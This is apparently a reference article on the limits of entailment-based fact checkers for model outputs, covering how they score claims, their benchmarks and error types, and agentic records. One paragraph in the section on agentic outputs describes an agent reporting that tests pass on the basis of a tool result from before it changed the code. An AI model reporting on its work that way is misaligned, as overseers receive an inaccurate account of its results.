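# Limits of entailment-based fact checkers on long, multi-step and agentic model outputs

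## What does it mean for a source to entail a claim?

An entailment-based fact checker is a program that estimates whether a source supports a claim. The source can be a news article, a web page from a search engine or the output of a software tool. The claim is usually a statement by a language model. Developers use these checkers to find invented details in summaries, compare models and clean training data. Researchers first developed the method on pairs of short sentences, and users now apply it to long reports, chains of reasoning and records of AI agents' actions.

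Entailment in this field is looser than logical proof. The working definition comes from Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE), a series of research competitions that began in 2005 under the PASCAL research network. According to *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given ordinary knowledge of language and the world. In one test pair, the text reports that a shootout in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. He could in theory have died of his wounds a year later, but the annotators marked the pair as true because the guidelines counted a very probable inference as entailment.

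### Three labels and two verdicts

The source in this example is a report from an imaginary local paper: "The town library reopened on Monday, six weeks after a flood closed it. The repairs cost 80,000 euros, and the council paid."

- "The library stayed shut for more than a month." The source **entails** this claim: a reader who accepts the source would accept the claim too.
- "The library reopened on Friday." The source **contradicts** it.
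- "The flood ruined the library's map collection." The source is **neutral**: it gives no grounds for accepting or rejecting the claim.

A natural language inference (NLI) model is trained to sort pairs of texts under these three labels. Much of the early training data came from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015). For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, they showed workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their examples were animals outdoors (definitely true), puppies chasing a stick (possibly true) and pets sitting on a couch (definitely false).

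Labeling a pair of sentences a contradiction assumes that both describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat; otherwise the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying both sentences to one photo. A claim can also closely resemble the source and still be neutral. Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues describe such a pair from the 2008 competition in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. In the source, a tornado kills four people at a boy scout camp, and the hypothesis is that it killed four boy scouts. The correct label is "unknown", their word for neutral.

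Most checkers give only two verdicts, supported and not supported, and count both contradicted and neutral claims as not supported. This makes sense for summaries because, as Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, material absent from the article is neutral in NLI terms but still unwanted in a summary. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 checking methods on 11 datasets, merges the labels in the same way. Many prompted judges, which are general language models instructed to give a verdict, also merge them. For example, the judge prompt in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) assigns a "No" both to fabricated claims and to claims merely missing from the sources. Merging the labels loses information, because a contradiction means that the source or the claim is wrong, whereas a neutral claim may only need a different source.

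Checkers also differ in what they count as "supported". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a claim as supported if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the claim filled in. The prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) requires the document to at least strongly imply the claim. Hard cases depend on how much the reader may add to the source. For example, a source might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, while the claim says that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Rashkin and colleagues note that accepting this claim takes arithmetic plus the knowledge that these three films are the trilogy. *TRUE* excludes external knowledge, so two sound checkers could disagree about the claim without either making an error.

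### Support, truth and the accuracy of the whole

Suppose the paper misprinted the bill, and the repairs really cost 120,000 euros. The claim that they cost 80,000 is then false, but a perfect checker passes it because the source supports it. Comparing the two texts could not reveal the mistake. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures.

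The reverse case, a true claim that the source does not entail, is common in practice. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The machine-written summary correctly calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, although his title and first name don't appear in the article. The team checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries. They found 55 that garbled something in the article and another 862 that had no support in it. Of those 862, 441 were true. The other 421 were false, or the annotators could find nothing online to settle them.

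An earlier study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), found a much higher error rate. Over 90% of the material that summarization models added from outside the article was erroneous. However, the study used older models and judged whole summaries, so a single wrong name made a summary count as erroneous. How often a rejected claim is true therefore depends on the model that wrote it and on the size of the unit that people judge. Maynez and colleagues also had annotators assess the summaries that BBC journalists had written for the same articles, which they presumed to be true, and 76.9% contained something that the article did not support.

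Researchers usually call support "faithfulness" and truth "factuality", and some now measure them separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) labels each claim's origin and correctness. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with a context that contains the answer and a minimally altered one that lacks it. A correct answer given the altered context suggests that the model answered from memory. A single entailment score cannot measure faithfulness and factuality separately. Maynez and colleagues found that such scores had a rank correlation (1 for perfect agreement in order, 0 for none) of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness and 0.26 with human judgments of factuality.

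Whether an output as a whole is accurate is a further question. FActScore, a 2023 measure described in O'Connor's lecture slides *Factuality* (2025), breaks a text into short facts and reports the percentage that a chosen knowledge source supports. One ChatGPT biography of an actress scored 66.7% and one by a weaker model scored 10.0%, while an all-or-nothing verdict would have given both zero. The percentage is more informative, but it counts a wrong birthplace the same as a wrong criminal conviction, and it doesn't measure omissions. Maynez and colleagues observe that an article always entails its own first sentence, so a "summary" that copies this sentence scores 100% for support however much it leaves out.

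### From sentence pairs to machine-written summaries

The organizers of the 2005 competition wanted one generic task that would serve many applications. One was summarization, where entailment would be used to find redundancy rather than errors. If one sentence of a summary entails another, the second is redundant. Using entailment to catch errors became attractive once neural summarizers began writing their own sentences instead of copying them. Falke and colleagues found mistakes in about a quarter of the summaries from two leading systems of the time.

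They then tested whether NLI models could help. For each article they took several alternative summaries and used an NLI model to pick the one that the article seemed to support best. In a sample of 107 articles that had both a right and a wrong summary, the summarizer's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. The strongest of five NLI models, built on the language model BERT, cut this to 28.0%, but two of the others made it worse. In a separate test of 100 articles, run with a weaker model before the BERT model was ready, the share of wrong summaries rose from 26% to 29%, a change too small to prove harm. Individual cases show the models' errors more clearly. One article reported that a home built for a former prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a score of at least 96% to the false sentence "the home was built for inspection,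 just a day after his sudden passing".

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) found a similar result with a different method in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. On 503 summary sentences, a BERT model with standard NLI training scored 51.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Their own model, trained on news sentences they had deliberately corrupted, scored 74.2%.

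Part of the trouble was that the training data used short source texts. The source sentences in Bowman and colleagues' corpus average 14 words and punctuation marks, while a news article has hundreds. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the effect. An NLI model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the document did not support the last sentence. When the same model compared one document sentence with one summary sentence at a time, that last sentence never scored above 0.04. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes, Herudek and Wang, 2020) found that harder training examples also improved results on Falke and colleagues' ranking task. By 2022 a much larger NLI model was among the best methods in *TRUE*. The early failures were therefore due more to the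 models of 2019 and the way people gave them text than to entailment as a test. However, the leading methods in *TRUE* missed subtle errors and did worse on sources of more than 200 words.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

Here are ten claims about the library, each with a person's label and a support score from an invented checker. The checker accepts any claim that scores 0.5 or more.

| Claim | Person's label | Score | Outcome |
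|---|---|---|---|
| The library reopened on Monday. | Supported | 0.99 | Rightly accepted |
| A flood closed the library. | Supported | 0.97 | Rightly accepted |
| The council paid for the repairs. | Supported | 0.95 | Rightly accepted |
| The repairs cost 80,000 euros. | Supported | 0.93 | Rightly accepted |
| The library stayed shut for more than a month. | Supported | 0.88 | Rightly accepted |
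| The repairs cost less than 100,000 euros. | Supported | 0.41 | False alarm |
| The council paid 80,000 euros for new books. | Not supported | 0.90 | False acceptance |
| The library reopened six weeks before the flood. | Not supported | 0.71 | False acceptance |
| The flood ruined the library's map collection. | Not supported | 0.22 | Rightly rejected |
| The library reopened on Friday. | Not supported | 0.08 | Rightly rejected |

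A false acceptance is a claim that the checker passes although the source doesn't support it, and a false alarm is a claim that the checker rejects although the source supports it. Both are defined by support rather than truth because the person who labelled the claims also had only the source to go by.

Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are right, here 2 of 3, or 67%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.57. The same formula gives 0.77 for the supported claims, and macro F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.67. Averaging matters because a checker that accepted every claim would be right on 60% of them, but its macro F1 would be only 0.38. Real test sets are more lopsided than this one. In the six compiled by Laban and colleagues, the share of consistent summaries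 runs from 6.6% to 90.6%.

Unlike all these figures, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the checker rates a randomly chosen unsupported claim as less likely to be supported than a randomly chosen supported one, and guessing would give 50%. The table has 24 such pairs, and the checker orders 21 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 87.5%. With a cut-off of 0.92, it would catch all four unsupported claims but raise one more false alarm. But nobody knows the best cut-off in advance, and a checker with a good AUROC can still be used with a poor one.

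Precision also depends on how common unsupported claims are. If the same checker, with the same error rates, were run on a report in which 1% of claims were unsupported, only about 3% of its rejections would be correct.

### Long, multi-step and agentic outputs

Each pair in the 2005 competition had a text of one or two sentences and a hypothesis that was usually shorter. Annotators replaced pronouns with names so that the text and hypothesis could each be understood on their own. Newer uses depart from these conditions in different ways.

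Entailment-based fact checkers assume that the source and the claim are both short and self-contained, and this assumption fails for long outputs. A research report, for example, contains hundreds of claims that depend on one another. "It fell by half the next year" can't be checked until someone works out what fell and in which year. The sources are long too, and often someone must find them first.

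In a multi-step output, each reasoning step builds on earlier ones, so the source for step five may be step four, which the same model wrote. The source is then not independent, and a false step can fully support the next false step. Accepting inferences that are only "very probable" also increases the risk of error as steps accumulate. If each of 20 steps follows with 95% probability, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them hold is about 36%.

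An agentic output records a model running commands, editing files and reading what its tools return. Rashkin and colleagues define support for declarative sentences whose meaning is clear once the time is fixed, and an agent's record often meets neither condition. "Delete the old backups" is a command, so no source can make it true or false. The 2005 guidelines had annotators ignore tense, which did little harm with news stories but can matter when an agent changes the thing it reports on. If an agent runs its tests, changes the code and then reports that the tests pass, a tool result supports its claim, but that result describes the code before the change.

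## How do entailment checkers turn a text into a score?

An NLI model gives its three labels probabilities that add up to 1, and most checkers use the entailment probability as their score. That is enough for checking one sentence against another, but a report and its source each contain many sentences, so a checker also needs rules for splitting the two texts and combining the scores of the pieces. The main checkers published between 2021 and 2024 differ in these rules and in their training data.

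### A score for every pair of sentences

SummaC, from Laban and colleagues, compares single sentences. Suppose the source has three of them:

1. "The council set aside 50,000 euros to repair the flooded library, which reopened on Monday."
2. "The repairs cost 80,000 euros."
3. "A charity replaced the ruined books."

A language model summarizes this in two sentences. SummaC runs its NLI model on all six pairs and puts the entailment scores in a matrix. With invented scores, the matrix might look like this:

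| Source sentence | "The library reopened on Monday." | "The repairs cost more than the council had set aside." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (budget and reopening) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 (cost) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 (books) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the maximum of each column and then the mean of the maxima, so this summary scores (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. Laban and colleagues call this version "zero-shot" because the combining steps need no training. For an output of N sentences, the formula is

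score = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ E(i, j),

where E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence j entails output sentence i.

The source supports both summary sentences, but the overspend claim follows only from source sentences 1 and 2 together, because one gives the budget and the other gives the cost. Scores of 0.3 and 0.4 are therefore reasonable for the separate pairs, and the true claim gets 0.4, the higher of the two. An invented claim whose best match was also 0.4 would give the summary the same score of 0.65.

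Laban and colleagues recognized this problem, which they call "sentence fusion", and tried larger blocks of source text. Blocks of two sentences raised balanced accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7% in the trained version of SummaC described below. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported items, so guessing gives 50%.) The blocks did not overlap (sentences 1 and 2 formed one block and sentences 3 and 4 the next), so a claim that needed sentences 2 and 3 would still have failed.

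A more flexible remedy is to run the NLI model again on the highest-scoring sentences. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, first score each source sentence separately. They then join the sentences with the highest entailment scores and those with the highest contradiction scores into one short text, and run the model on that. In the library example, taking the top two for entailment would put the budget and the cost in the same text. On claims about contracts averaging 80 sentences, a second pass with five sentences of each kind raised the average F1 from 0.415 to 0.528 for a model with no training on contracts. The method depends on the first pass ranking a needed sentence highly even when that sentence proves nothing by itself.

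The other version of SummaC uses the whole column instead of only its maximum. It sorts the column's scores into 50 equal bins from 0 to 1 and counts the scores in each. With five bins instead of 50, the scores for the reopening (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) become the counts 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the scores for the overspend (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) become 0, 2, 1, 0, 0. A small convolutional layer, in effect one learned weight per bin, turns the counts into a score for the sentence, and the mean of these scores is the score for the text. Laban and colleagues fitted the weights on 10,000 of Kryściński and colleagues' training pairs. Using the whole column reduces the influence of a single outlier. But the counts are the same whether two sentences with middling scores support the claim together or merely share some words with it.

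Comparing every pair of sentences also takes time. Checking a three-sentence summary against a 33-sentence article takes 99 runs of the NLI model. On articles of about that length, SummaC processed around 430 documents a minute, while an NLI model given each full article and summary at once processed 6,200.

### Giving the model more of the source at once

The NLI metric in *TRUE* takes the whole source as the premise and the whole output as the hypothesis, and uses the entailment probability as the score. The model is T5 with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on Adversarial NLI, about 163,000 pairs that people wrote to fool existing NLI models. Schuster and colleagues report that the source texts in Adversarial NLI average 80 tokens (words or parts of words), several times the length of Bowman and colleagues' photo captions. T5 receives both the library's budget and its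 cost, so it can in principle combine them. But its input is limited to 2,048 tokens, and it returns one number for the entire output, which doesn't show which sentence is at fault.

AlignScore, which Zha, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, is a compromise between the two designs. It splits the output into sentences but the source into chunks of about 350 words. According to *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), AlignScore's training set has 4.7 million examples from seven tasks: NLI, fact verification, paraphrase, text similarity, question answering, information retrieval and summarization. The idea is that all seven involve judging whether one text agrees with another, so a single "alignment" function can learn from all of them. The model estimates the probability that each chunk and sentence are aligned. As in zero-shot SummaC, it then takes the maximum over chunks for each sentence and averages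 these maximums over sentences.

A chunk of 350 words usually holds a dozen sentences or more, so two facts from the same paragraph can jointly support a claim, but two facts in different chunks still can't. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) uses overlapping chunks, which helps when a boundary falls between neighboring sentences but not when the facts are pages apart.

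Large chunks help little if the model hasn't learned to combine information across sentences. *MiniCheck* (2024) addresses this by training on synthetic examples, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated in two ways.

One method of generating supported and unsupported examples starts from about 400 claims in Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 splits each claim into small facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together, and then a document that contains all these sentences. For a claim that a stadium has a capacity of 3,000, the document includes its earlier capacity of 1,500 and a renovation that doubled it, but not the figure 3,000. To get an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the two sentences. A separate check then confirms that the claim no longer follows, which is necessary because 53% of the rewritten documents still supported the claim.

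The other method starts from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarizes part of an article in one sentence. The researchers then delete the article's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks after each deletion whether the remaining text still supports the summary. The training data therefore includes the same claim labeled both supported and unsupported, with nearly identical sources, so matching words works poorly.

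The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 pairs from Adversarial NLI to train its main model, a version of Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters. The model takes a source chunk of about 500 words and one sentence, and it returns the probability that the chunk supports the sentence, with 0.5 as the usual cut-off. When there are several source documents, *MiniCheck* uses the highest score, which assumes that a single document is enough to support each claim. Three of the researchers labeled 80 examples by hand, and the automatic labels matched their agreed answer about 79% of the time. Many of the disputed cases involved disagreement about how much a reader may infer.

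| Checker | Input to the model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | One source sentence, one output sentence | Two collections of NLI pairs | Mean of the maxima |
| SummaC, convolutional | One source sentence, one output sentence | The same, plus 10,000 synthetic examples for the weights | Mean of the learned sentence scores |
| T5 in *TRUE* | Whole source and whole output, up to 2,048 tokens | About 163,000 adversarial NLI pairs | Entailment probability |
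| AlignScore | Source chunk of about 350 words, one output sentence | 4.7 million examples from seven tasks | Mean of the maxima |
| Flan-T5 in *MiniCheck* | Source chunk of about 500 words, one claim | 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 adversarial NLI pairs | Probability of support |

Researchers still use most of these designs, though they are old for this field. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* scores machine-written biomedical abstracts with SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) includes AlignScore among its metrics. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a later MiniCheck model, with 7 billion parameters, as its verifier. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) still tests giving an NLI model the whole source, though with a different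 model, alongside sentence-by-sentence scoring.

Some larger systems also use plain NLI models. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, uses one as the second stage of a hallucination detector. A first model flags suspicious stretches of text, then the NLI model removes false positives and sorts the remaining flagged text by type of problem.

### What the maximum, the mean and the minimum hide

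Taking the maximum score over source sentences works much better than taking the mean or minimum. Source sentence 1 states that the library reopened on Monday, but the mean of that column is only 0.4 because the other two sentences are about something else. When Laban and colleagues replaced the maximum with a mean, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 62.8%, and with a minimum it fell to 55.7%.

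*T-FIX* (2025), which scores explanations against experts' criteria, also supports the maximum with a proof that it is the only rule with four properties its designers wanted. One is that no combination of partial matches should score higher than the best single match. This is sensible for their purpose, but it fails in the example of the library's overspend, where two partial matches together give full support.

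Taking the maximum also hides disagreement within the source. If a later sentence read "Correction: the library reopened on Tuesday", the claim about Monday would keep its 0.9. *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking pipeline, therefore records both the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score among the retrieved passages. It uses both scores to label the claim true, false or uncertain, with cut-offs of 0.60 and a margin of 0.10. The stricter "conservative" rule in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* marks a claim as contradicted if any source sentence contradicts it, however strongly others support it. One mistaken contradiction is therefore enough to reject a correct claim.

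Choosing how to combine scores is harder on the output side. Suppose a text has 20 sentences, of which 19 score 0.95 and one invented sentence scores 0.05. The mean is 0.905, which is high, and adding more correct sentences would raise it further. The minimum, 0.05, reveals the invented sentence, but it would be the same if ten sentences were invented and each scored 0.05. Using the minimum also makes false alarms more likely as a text gets longer. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of correct sentences, independently of one another, a text of 40 correct sentences has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm.

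The harmonic mean lies between the two. It divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, which gives low scores extra weight. The 20-sentence text gets exactly 0.5. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* uses this rule for whole responses and accepts those that score above 0.5, so it would reject this one. The text would have passed if the invented sentence had scored 0.06. When the paper splits a single claim into parts, it requires support for every part, which amounts to using the minimum.

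Experiments on summaries don't settle which output rule is best. Using the maximum on the source side, Laban and colleagues measured 72.1% for the mean over summary sentences, 68.8% for the minimum and 69.1% for the maximum. Schuster and colleagues found a slight advantage for the minimum on the same benchmark, but only after their second pass over the best source sentences. That pass probably corrected some of the wrongly low scores that make a minimum unreliable. Most of these summaries had three sentences or fewer, so neither result helps much in choosing a rule for a report with hundreds. For long outputs, keeping the separate sentence scores is safer than relying on any single number.

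### Judges that write their answer

A prompted judge needs no matrix, because the source and the claim go into one prompt. The simplest score is the verdict itself, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge can also give a number. In one of its prompts, *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) asks for a probability between 0 and 1 and uses the number the model writes.

The same paper also derives a score from the model's internal probabilities. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "Yes" has 0.56, "No" has 0.24 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the score is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. The written verdict would be "Yes" both for this claim and for one that scores 0.99. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats the written verdict as a one-bit version of the score, because it loses most of the information needed to rank claims by how doubtful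 they are.

The probability of the verdict token stops working as a score when the judge writes out its reasoning before answering. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured this probability in 279 such responses and found a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. The reasoning has already fixed the answer, so a probability near 1 shows only that the verdict matches the preceding text.

Judges of this kind can be expensive. *MiniCheck* reports that running GPT-4 on its test set of about 13,000 claims cost $107 in 2024, against $0.24 for its own largest model. This gap is one reason to build small models that reason. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write a short rationale and then a verdict. They started with the development half of the MiniCheck team's benchmark, which contains about 30,400 human-labeled claims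 with sources. They had GPT-4o-mini write a rationale and a verdict for each claim, then trained on the 24,100 examples in which its verdict agreed with the human label.

The finished model reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on the other half of the benchmark, compared with 57.5% for a version trained to give only the verdict. The model needed training to write useful rationales, since the untrained Gemma model dropped from 55.7% to 51.4% when the prompt asked for reasoning. Results were best with medium-length rationales. Very short ones often came with a "yes" based on shared wording, and very long ones came with too many rejections, although Rao and colleagues note that harder claims also tend to produce longer rationales.

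The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reasoning. On a separate set of scientific claims, the verdict-only version scored 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Something besides a lack of reasoning ability, perhaps badly formatted answers, may therefore have lowered its results.

### Models that return only a probability

Decision models, which spread quickly in 2026, answer a question with fixed options by giving a probability for each option, without generating any text. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a community index of more than 170 of them. A classic NLI model works this way for one question with three options, while a decision model accepts new questions and options, such as "Does the source support this claim fully, partly or not at all?" Some are separate models, while others use the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to the option letters,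 much like the yes-or-no score above.

The main promised advantage of decision models is calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are supported. Ordinary NLI training doesn't guarantee this, and Schuster and colleagues warn against treating their model's scores as probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes how two decision models are trained for calibration. The developer of Jev, a commercial model, uses a special stage of reinforcement learning. Laya, an open model, is trained partly with a reward based on proper scoring rules, which give the highest average reward when the stated probability equals the true frequency.

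Calibration would give combined scores a clear meaning. If the library summary's 0.9 and 0.4 were calibrated, their mean of 0.65 would be the expected share of supported sentences. The chance that the source supports both sentences would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the two were independent. Without calibration, 0.65 is useful only for ranking texts or for comparing with a cut-off.

Current decision models often overstate the probability of their top answer, and their calibration shifts with the wording of the question, according to the research that *Commit or Abstain?* reviews. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) adds two requirements that matter for checking claims. The order of the options should not affect the answer, and the model should be able to indicate that no option applies.

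Whatever produces the score, someone has to choose a cut-off. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, observe that people often leave it at the default of 0.50 without testing whether that suits their task. This can make older checkers less accurate. In *MiniCheck*'s comparison, convolutional SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 71.3% when the researchers tuned the cut-off separately for each dataset, and 62.1% when they used 0.5 throughout. The largest MiniCheck model lost only 0.4 points. Tuning requires labeled examples of the same kind of text, and a team that has just started checking a new kind of output usually lacks them.

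## How accurate are they on single claims, and which errors do they miss?

The usual test for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, the MiniCheck team's benchmark. Its test set has 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets, and a public leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, averaged across the datasets. Scores have risen little since the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model of 2024, which scores 77.4%. The best published entry in November 2026, a decision model called nimble-v4-max, scores 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reach the same figure with a product they sell that combines two decision models and a general language model. Their 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so the order of the leading entries means little.

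Accuracy varies much more between datasets than between checkers. The combined system scores 90.6% on REVEAL, which comes from chains of reasoning, and 60.0% on ExpertQA, which comes from answers to experts' questions. The six leading published entries all score between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. One of the two decision models accepts 89% of supported claims and rejects 67% of unsupported ones, while the combined system accepts 82% and rejects 77%. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) likewise found that a decision model and a frontier model tied in accuracy on 495 of the benchmark's claims but made different errors.

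The reliability of a pass depends on the text. In RAGTruth, which covers text that models wrote from supplied documents, about 8% of the claims are unsupported. The combined system catches 91% of them, and fewer than 1% of the claims it passes are unsupported. But it also rejects 15% of the supported claims, and because most claims are supported, two of every three rejections are false alarms. On summaries of CNN news articles, it catches only 33 of 57 unsupported claims, and 5% of the claims it passes are unsupported, compared with 10% of all claims.

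### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some of a checker's apparent errors are errors in the human labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such errors in a sample from 14 datasets. Eleven came from LLM-AggreFact, and the others were SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer (claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (complex claims, including ones about financial tables and structured data). The team removed claims that can't be verified in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims that nearly copied the source. After they also balanced the labels, 1,749 examples remained.

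To avoid rereading every example, the researchers had four language models give a verdict and reasons for each one. At least one verdict differed from the human label in 40% of examples. Another model then kept only the examples where the reasons looked complete, coherent and sound. Two of the researchers read each of the remaining 344. They found that 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous, and they sided with the original label against the model in the other 68.

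The wrong and ambiguous examples together make up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, because they filtered and balanced the sample and did not read the other 1,405 examples.

Some of the ambiguous cases depend on outside knowledge, for example that "United" and "Red Devils" are both names for Manchester United. Others depend on rounding, such as whether a source that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

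The team put the ambiguous examples into a separate set, GrayFacts. The rest, with corrected labels, became ClearFacts. They tested 12 general models and MiniCheck-7B, but left the four models that had helped to find the bad labels out of the ranking. These are the macro F1 scores of the top five before the cleaning, when the prompts contained no worked examples:

| Model | Before cleaning | On ClearFacts |
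|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck's fall probably overstates its weakness. The team inspected only examples where at least one of four general models disagreed with the label, so their corrections tended to favor general models. Leaving those four out of the ranking reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since other general models are likely to judge similarly. Any wrong label that all four accepted would have stayed in ClearFacts.

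The same selection explains much of the strange result on GrayFacts, where o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels and MiniCheck 30.9. Agreement between two strong models is a fairer sign of ambiguity than these scores. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

### Claims that need several facts

Even on the cleaned data, MiniCheck's performance depends heavily on the kind of claim. It comes close to the best checker in the study, o1 with nine worked examples in the prompt, on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, but falls far behind it on complex claims. The table gives macro F1 scores, where guessing would score about 50.

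| Checker | LLM-AggreFact datasets | CoverBench | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with nine examples | 85.4 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Adversarial NLI | 80.8 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ClearCheck (the same, plus multi-hop data) | 81.1 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

An appendix to the same paper gives higher scores on the cleaned data: 90.9, 78.5 and 87.9 for o1, and 86.7, 60.0 and 76.8 for MiniCheck. These fit the paper's overall o1 score of 88.7 better than the table's scores do. The gaps are slightly larger but follow the same pattern.

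Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck to try to close the gap with better training data. A language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it and answers the question using another article. For example, "Computers can execute programs" leads to "What is a computer program?" and then to the article on programs. After several rounds, the model writes a claim that needs all the collected articles to support it. Removing some of the articles or changing a detail of the claim produces an unsupported example.

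Adding 25,200 such examples to the training data brought ClearCheck about three-fifths of the way from MiniCheck's score to o1's on HoVer, and two-fifths of the way on CoverBench. Results on the simpler datasets barely changed. ClearCheck's overall score was 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning, so the large benefit of reasoning that Rao and colleagues measured in their much smaller model may not apply to larger ones.

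Those results are from early 2025. In August 2026, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (*TriQua*) tested two newer open-weight models on ClearFacts, again with worked examples in the prompt. The better one, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, scored 89.6 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, 81.3 on CoverBench and 85.2 on HoVer. It scored higher than o1 did in the appendix on CoverBench and slightly lower on the other two. A version with three times as many parameters did no better.

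This may be a limit of the test as much as of the models. Liu and colleagues read 50 errors that their claim-splitting method made on ClearFacts. The two main causes were excessive strictness and labels that were still flawed or ambiguous after the cleaning. The comparison also doesn't show how well the best current models would do, because the two Qwen models were not the strongest of 2026.

### Errors within one claim

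The eight labels used in SciHal, a 2025 competition on answers to research questions, are useful for sorting the errors. Li, Palfi and colleagues organized the competition at the publisher Elsevier and describe it in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (2025). The table illustrates the labels with an invented source: "In a trial with 120 adults over 65, the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points. It may also reduce headaches."

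| Label | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Entailment | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 65. |
| Numeric error | The drug lowered blood pressure by 16 points. |
| Entity error | The drug lowered cholesterol by 6 points. |
| Opposite meaning | The drug did not lower blood pressure. |
| Missing information | The drug lowers blood pressure. |
| Misrepresentation | The drug reduces headaches. |
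| Related but unverifiable | The drug does not harm the kidneys. |
| Unrelated and unverifiable | The hospital opened in 1962. |

No label specifically covers overgeneralization or dropped qualifiers. The fifth example leaves out the age group and the sixth leaves out "may", so they are shown with the labels that would most naturally fit such errors.

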